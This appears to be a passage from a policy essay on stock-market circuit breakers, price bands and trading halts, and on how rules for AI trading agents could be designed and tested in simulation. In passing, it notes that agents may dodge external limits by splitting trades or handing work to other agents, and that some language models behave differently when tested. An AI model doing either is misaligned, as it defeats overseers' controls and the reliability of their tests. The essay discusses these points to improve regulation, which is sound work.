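Hong Kong's exchange has used temporary price bands for individual shares since 2016. If an order would trade a large company's shares more than 10% away from their price five minutes earlier, the exchange rejects it and starts a five-minute cooling-off period. Trading continues during that period, but only within the band. A share that stood at HK$50 can trade between HK$45 and HK$55, so an anxious holder can still sell at HK$45 if anyone will buy.

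This reduces the fear of being locked out, but most of the protection probably comes from the band lasting only five minutes. Korea's old limits also let trading continue inside the band, but they lasted all day and produced the clearest magnet effect on record. A short band also makes a place at the front of the queue worth less. The large investors in Shenzhen profited because the limit held overnight and small investors paid more the next morning.

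Orders can still pile up at the edges of a price band. In Mizuta and Yagi's simulated market, sell orders stuck at the lower limit slowed the recovery, and a full trading halt worked better. Some futures exchanges deal with this by widening the band. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, some of its markets pause when the price hits a limit and resume with a wider one, while grain futures cannot trade past their daily limit.

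The new US overnight bands are 20% on each side, twice as wide as Hong Kong's. The SEC's order also sets a minimum width of $3 on each side for stocks that close at $1 or more, so a $10 stock can trade between $7 and $13. For a fund that aims for twice the daily return of a stock, the limit is 40% instead of 20%. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and bands based on the previous day's price would limit the reaction.

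Italy's exchange tried a more direct remedy for traders who trigger pauses deliberately. *A Two-Stage Non Discretionary Trading Suspension Mechanism* (2007) describes rules under which the exchange froze trading for five minutes when a price hit its limit and deleted the order that caused it. An auction followed only if the price hit the limit again. A buyer who pushes a share to its limit to get the first place in the queue would lose that place, but someone who only wants trading to stop would still succeed.

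### Secret, random and discretionary triggers

Traders can't plan exactly around a halt if they don't know what will trigger it. Subrahmanyam argues in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* that officials should be able to halt trading but should rarely do so. Unlike a price trigger, an official can consider whether prices are falling because buyers have disappeared or because the shares are worth less. Discretion also makes halts less predictable, which weakens the magnet effect, and the threat of a halt might make firms design their algorithms more carefully.

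Uncertainty can also make people sell sooner. Suppose the price will fall another point before the seller with two lots can sell the second. The regulator either announces a 7% trigger or draws one at random from a range centred on 7%.

| Trigger | She sells everything once the price is down |
|---|---|
| Known, 7% | 6% |
| Random, anywhere from 5% to 9% | 4.9% |
| Random, anywhere from 2% to 12% | 7.5% |

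Drawing the trigger at random from a narrow range makes things worse, because the trader starts to worry as soon as the price nears the bottom of the range. With a wide range, the risk of a halt at any one moment is small, so she waits longer. But a trigger drawn from the wide range has a 30% chance of halting the market after a fall of 5% or less, when a halt may do more harm than good.

In the only direct comparison of published and secret thresholds, Clapham found the same slowdown before European interruptions in both cases, so secrecy seems to make little difference to early selling when pauses are short. It may still help prevent traders from triggering pauses deliberately. When drafting new rules for EU trading venues in 2025, ESMA proposed that venues publish how often their safeguards trip, but it dropped the requirement after several respondents said that detailed figures could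 mislead investors or help manipulators. Venues would still have to publish how their safeguards work and report to regulators on their use.

Subrahmanyam's own objection to discretion is that investors may fear arbitrary halts. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) provide some support for that fear in *Why can’t I trade?*, a study of discretionary halts on US exchanges between 2012 and 2015. Five or more occurred on 97% of trading days, with an average price move of about 11%, and the exchanges' choices seemed to reflect their constituents' preferences as well as the stated aim of limiting volatility. Exchanges also used this power almost daily, whereas Subrahmanyam had in mind a rare deterrent.

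### Halting every venue together

Halting all venues at once stops people from moving their trades elsewhere. During the flash crash of 2010, Chicago's futures market paused while New York's share market stayed open. Some investors had bought shares and sold futures to protect themselves against a fall. The exchanges later cancelled many of the share purchases but not the futures sales, and those investors lost money as the market recovered. Subrahmanyam's earlier review also cites a study of October 1989, when futures hit their limits and trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose substantially.

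Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a main European exchange paused briefly, trading on the satellite markets dried up too. This contradicts Subrahmanyam, who was sure in 2012 that trading would move away whenever a main exchange halted. Formal coordination adds little for short pauses. It matters more for long halts, and for rules that differ between shares and futures on the same index.

Halting all exchanges together gives traders more reason to sell early, because they can't trade elsewhere during the halt. It also means other exchanges can't keep prices available, as they did when the New York Stock Exchange failed in July 2015. As a partial safeguard against mistakes, Subrahmanyam suggests requiring price moves on more than one exchange before halting all of them, so that one freak trade can't stop the whole market. This would also make it more expensive to trigger a halt deliberately.

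### Counting by owner

A cap on each account gives people a reason to open more accounts. If a software service allows 60 requests a minute for each access key, a customer with ten keys can send 600. Counting all of a customer's keys together limits the customer to 60 again, just as US position limits apply to the combined holdings of all accounts that one trader controls. This stops customers from using extra keys to get around the cap, provided that the service can identify its customers. But it can hurt honest users, since one busy team can use up the allowance of another team in the same company.

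Owners can still move to a venue where their positions aren't counted, as Amaranth did, and probably will if another unit of exposure would earn more than the move costs.

A charge on every order or request, starting with the first, is harder to avoid by splitting activity across accounts, because the total is the same for one account or ten. But Italy's order fee thinned the order book, so a charge suits activity that a market can do without.

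### Limits outside the agent

Some limits, such as an instruction not to spend more than $10, work only if the agent cooperates. Software between the agent and the exchange can reject spending above $10 whatever the agent decides. The automatic freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulations also worked without the agent's cooperation. An agent can't override such a limit, but it may still split its trades, hand work to another agent or stop just short of it.

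The design of the software matters as much as its location. A shared budget has to set money aside before each purchase, or several agents can spend the same dollars. A limit should also block new orders instead of selling off what the agent holds, because forced sales turned small falls into collapses in the simulations. For agents that learn by trial and error, the record should mark an interruption as imposed from outside, for the reason given in the two-path example.

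External limits can also make people careless. Subrahmanyam warns that investors who rely on a circuit breaker may stop monitoring their own systems.

### Testing a rule against learners

A regulator could look for these responses before adopting a rule by running the simulated-market experiment outlined earlier on each candidate rule and measuring the costs once the learners' behaviour had settled. The simulation should include the ways real traders can get around a rule, including a second venue, related contracts and extra accounts. It should also include language-model agents that can read the rule's text, which the simulated traders in the previous section did not do.

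The test also needs several kinds of learner, because two standard algorithms can respond to the same interruption in opposite ways.

Central banks have begun building simulations of this kind. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, compares language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules. It examines how the models respond to constraints and what makes their decisions more alike. BIS says it will also cover behaviour under stress and possible interventions. The project studies how managers divide money among investments, so it would need adapting to test a trading halt.

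A simulation can show only the responses that its designers make possible. A model of NYMEX alone, for example, would have missed Amaranth's move to ICE. Traders can also ask for an exemption, argue with a compliance officer or lobby to change the rule, and few simulations include these options. A training run stops when its budget runs out, but traders have years to search for such responses and large sums to gain from finding them.

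Simulated traders may also behave unlike real ones. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) compares language models with people in laboratory markets, where each agent's decision changes the price the others face. A regulator could use a similar comparison to screen its simulated traders. A language model could pass and still be a poor stand-in for a real trader, because some models behave differently when they are being tested. Finding a way around a rule in a simulation is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none.

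### What authorities propose for AI trading

Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed whether AI traders need safeguards of their own in a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change*. She said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could make market swings larger in a crisis. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

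Breeden listed three possible remedies for the Bank's simulation work to explore. Markets could become resilient enough to absorb the agents' trades, agents' goals could include public policy aims, or authorities could have something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The speech contained no draft rule, but Seers (2026) describes it as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge in April that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing for herding.

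Giving agents public aims would raise the sellers' dilemma described earlier, in which a program that waited while its rivals sold did worst. If only one firm adopted restraint, it would lose money for its clients, so the requirement would have to cover everyone.

Traders and algorithms would adapt to a kill switch as they do to any other trigger. If it stopped all trading, they would have a reason to sell before it was triggered. If it stopped only AI orders, it would resemble the Korean sidecar, and firms could avoid it by having a person click "approve" on each trade. An AI-only switch would also stop any AI programs that were buying. Stopping only the faulty models, at the firms that run them, would do less damage, but someone would have to identify them within minutes.

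EU and US rule changes are less ambitious. ESMA's draft would require most venues to have both static and dynamic triggers, or to show their national regulator that one is enough. Venues would have to calibrate the triggers to each instrument's liquidity and volatility, take account of linked markets and past activations, and review the method at least once a year. EU law already requires national authorities to step in if a venue fails to halt trading when it should.

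The new overnight bands in the US are the first of two phases. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules, but the data may reflect how traders have adapted to the temporary bands. The SEC also published a November filing in which the exchange IEX changed how it resumes trading after a Level 3 halt.

### The case for recalibrating

Many people who run these safeguards think they already work. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the US exchanges, concluded that its price bands needed no further calibration for 2025. Recalibrating a safeguard can also improve it a lot. An earlier change to one reference price cut the number of pauses by more than 75%, and China's rule might have lasted if its triggers had been further apart.

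Subrahmanyam argues that when one badly designed algorithm suddenly sends prices far from any sensible value, traders don't expect it and so can't sell ahead of the halt. By this reasoning, the magnet effect matters little for the accidents that circuit breakers handle best. The argument holds for a crash that takes seconds, but the fall of May 2010 took many minutes, long enough for an algorithm to detect that a trigger was getting close.

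The 2025 figures for Limit Up-Limit Down also leave it unclear whether traders have adapted. Trading pauses rose 22.5% in a year. Most were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, where they rose from about 25 a day to about 31, even though the average volatility of Tier 2 company shares fell by 1%. Changes in how traders behave near the price band could explain the increase. So could a few very volatile stocks, and the typical stock in that tier did become more volatile. Annual counts can't distinguish these causes, but order records from just before each pause could.

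The evidence supports recalibrating short pauses in single stocks rather than redesigning them, since traders seldom rush to trade before a pause begins. The evidence for recalibration is weaker for whole-market halts, which are too rare to calibrate from experience, and for markets where many agents sell over several minutes. In the simulated market with 400 such agents, the band never tripped after the false headline. Making it more sensitive to sudden moves would not have helped, but adding a second, slower trigger might have.
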